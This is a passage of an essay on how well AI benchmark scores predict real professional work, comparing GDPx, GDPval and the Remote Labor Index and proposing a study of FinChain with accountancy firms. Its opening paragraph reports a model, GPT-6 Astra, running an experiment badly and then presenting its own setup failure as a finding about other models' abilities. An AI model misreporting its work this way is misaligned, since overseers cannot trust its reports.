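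Models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A report can contain this kind of mistake even if every calculation in it is right. Templated benchmarks consist almost entirely of clearly defined tasks, so their scores very likely overstate how well models perform on jobs that require judgement, such as running this experiment.

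### Whose work counts

The leading model can change with the sample of work tested. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which has 206 tasks from 14 partner organisations in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they consider it bad at software engineering. On Epoch's tasks in October, the earlier GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Claude Fable 5.1. The two results don't conflict, because the versions differ, but even the same models could rank differently on the two tests, since a research office and a chip designer need different kinds of work done.

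A single index hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch's index by field. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering. A software company that chose by the overall score would have picked the weaker model for its purpose. An accountancy firm has the same reason to look at FinChain's taxation and reporting topics separately instead of relying on an average that also covers trading and personal finance.

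Even among tests that imitate work, scores on one don't always predict scores on another. GDPval is a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, has published an extended version and lists five models' scores on both. Two of these models also have results on the Remote Labor Index, where human evaluators decide whether an AI's work on a project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The results in the last column come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

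| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's extended version | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 15.8% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | – |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | – |

Fable 5 ranks last of the five models on the original tasks and first on the extended ones. Only four of the ten pairs of models keep their order, so τ is −0.2. Without Fable 5, four of the remaining six pairs keep their order and τ is 0.33. The other four models score within 1.5 points of each other on the original tasks, so their order there may be luck. A benchmark can no longer rank leading models once their scores bunch together near the top, even if it could rank earlier ones. EngTrace is at risk of this because strong models already get 97 to 99 percent of its final answers right.

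The levels differ even more. Opus 4.8 got 84.5 percent on the original GDPval, but evaluators accepted its work on only 8.3 percent of the Remote Labor Index projects. The tests have different tasks, pass marks and software around the models, so there is no reason to expect equal scores. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews both tests and one other. Brand and Burnham expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do a whole job, and templated questions are even more self-contained.

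### A study that would settle the matter for one benchmark

None of these comparisons pairs a templated domain benchmark with a sample of practitioners' work. The search studies used freely generated questions, Thellmann and colleagues compared exams with other exams, and Epoch's index combines many benchmarks. They show how transfer can fail, but not how well a model's FinChain score predicts an accountant's verdict on its work. A study of FinChain could test this in five steps.

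1. Twenty small accountancy firms keep every request they receive for three months, along with the attached files. The researchers remove names and draw 200 requests at random.
2. Accountants who haven't seen any model's results mark which requests involve a calculation that FinChain covers.
3. About 30 models from different developers answer both the FinChain questions and the 200 requests, with the same tools and settings for both.
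4. Experienced accountants grade the replies without knowing who wrote them. The replies that the firms actually sent are mixed in with the models'.
5. Before any grading begins, the researchers publish how they will calculate the level, the ranking and the gain.

Random selection matters because people tend to choose tasks they know or find interesting. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, an earlier trial from February 2026, used three tasks that its author chose with an admitted bias towards his own work. Such a selection can show where a model fails, but not how often. A random sample also includes the vague, tedious and unanswerable requests that nobody would think to put in a test.

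Marking the requests that FinChain covers would distinguish two reasons for poor transfer. If models fail at the calculations it covers once the figures are spread over several files, the templates present their data too neatly. If models succeed at those calculations but fail at the other requests, the templates are adequate for what they cover, and the benchmark needs other kinds of task.

The firms' own replies are a baseline for judging a model's result. If the graders would send 70 percent of the model's replies unchanged and 80 percent of the accountants' replies, the model is only 10 percentage points below the accountants.

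The ranking must include many models. If the measured correlation between FinChain scores and the accountants' grades were 0.8, its uncertainty would depend on the number of models as follows.

| Models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

The researchers could learn almost nothing from five models, but thirty would be enough to distinguish a strong relationship between benchmark scores and performance on practitioners' tasks from a weak one, if the models were independent. Versions of one model tend to succeed and fail together, so the researchers should recalculate the correlation with each developer's models left out in turn, much as Thellmann and colleagues did with model families. They should also report the correlation for the ten strongest models alone, because a firm would choose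 from that group.

Researchers would then have to check whether FinChain predicts the grades better than a general mathematics test does. If both correlate with the grades at 0.8, and adding the FinChain score to the mathematics score doesn't improve the prediction, the finance templates have contributed nothing specific to finance. A clear improvement would justify the time experts spent writing them.

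Gains from one version of a model to the next are the hardest to measure. If the two versions get different verdicts on 20 percent of the 200 requests, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a real gain of four points could easily go unnoticed. The 30 models should therefore include at least ten pairs of successive versions, so that the researchers can check across all the pairs whether larger gains on FinChain tend to go with larger gains on the requests.

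Most of the cost is grading. Thirty models answering 200 requests each produce 6,000 replies. If one accountant grades every reply, a second grades a random fifth to measure agreement, and each reading takes ten minutes, grading takes 1,200 hours. That is expensive for a university group but modest for a developer or a professional body, and researchers could use the same graded replies to check every other finance benchmark.

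The study's result would also go out of date. Training a new model on FinChain's public templates could raise the model's score without improving its work for clients, which would weaken the correlation for models trained this way. Repeating the study with some private templates would show whether this had happened. If the accountants' grades correlated with the private scores but not the public ones, firms should stop using the public scores to choose a model.
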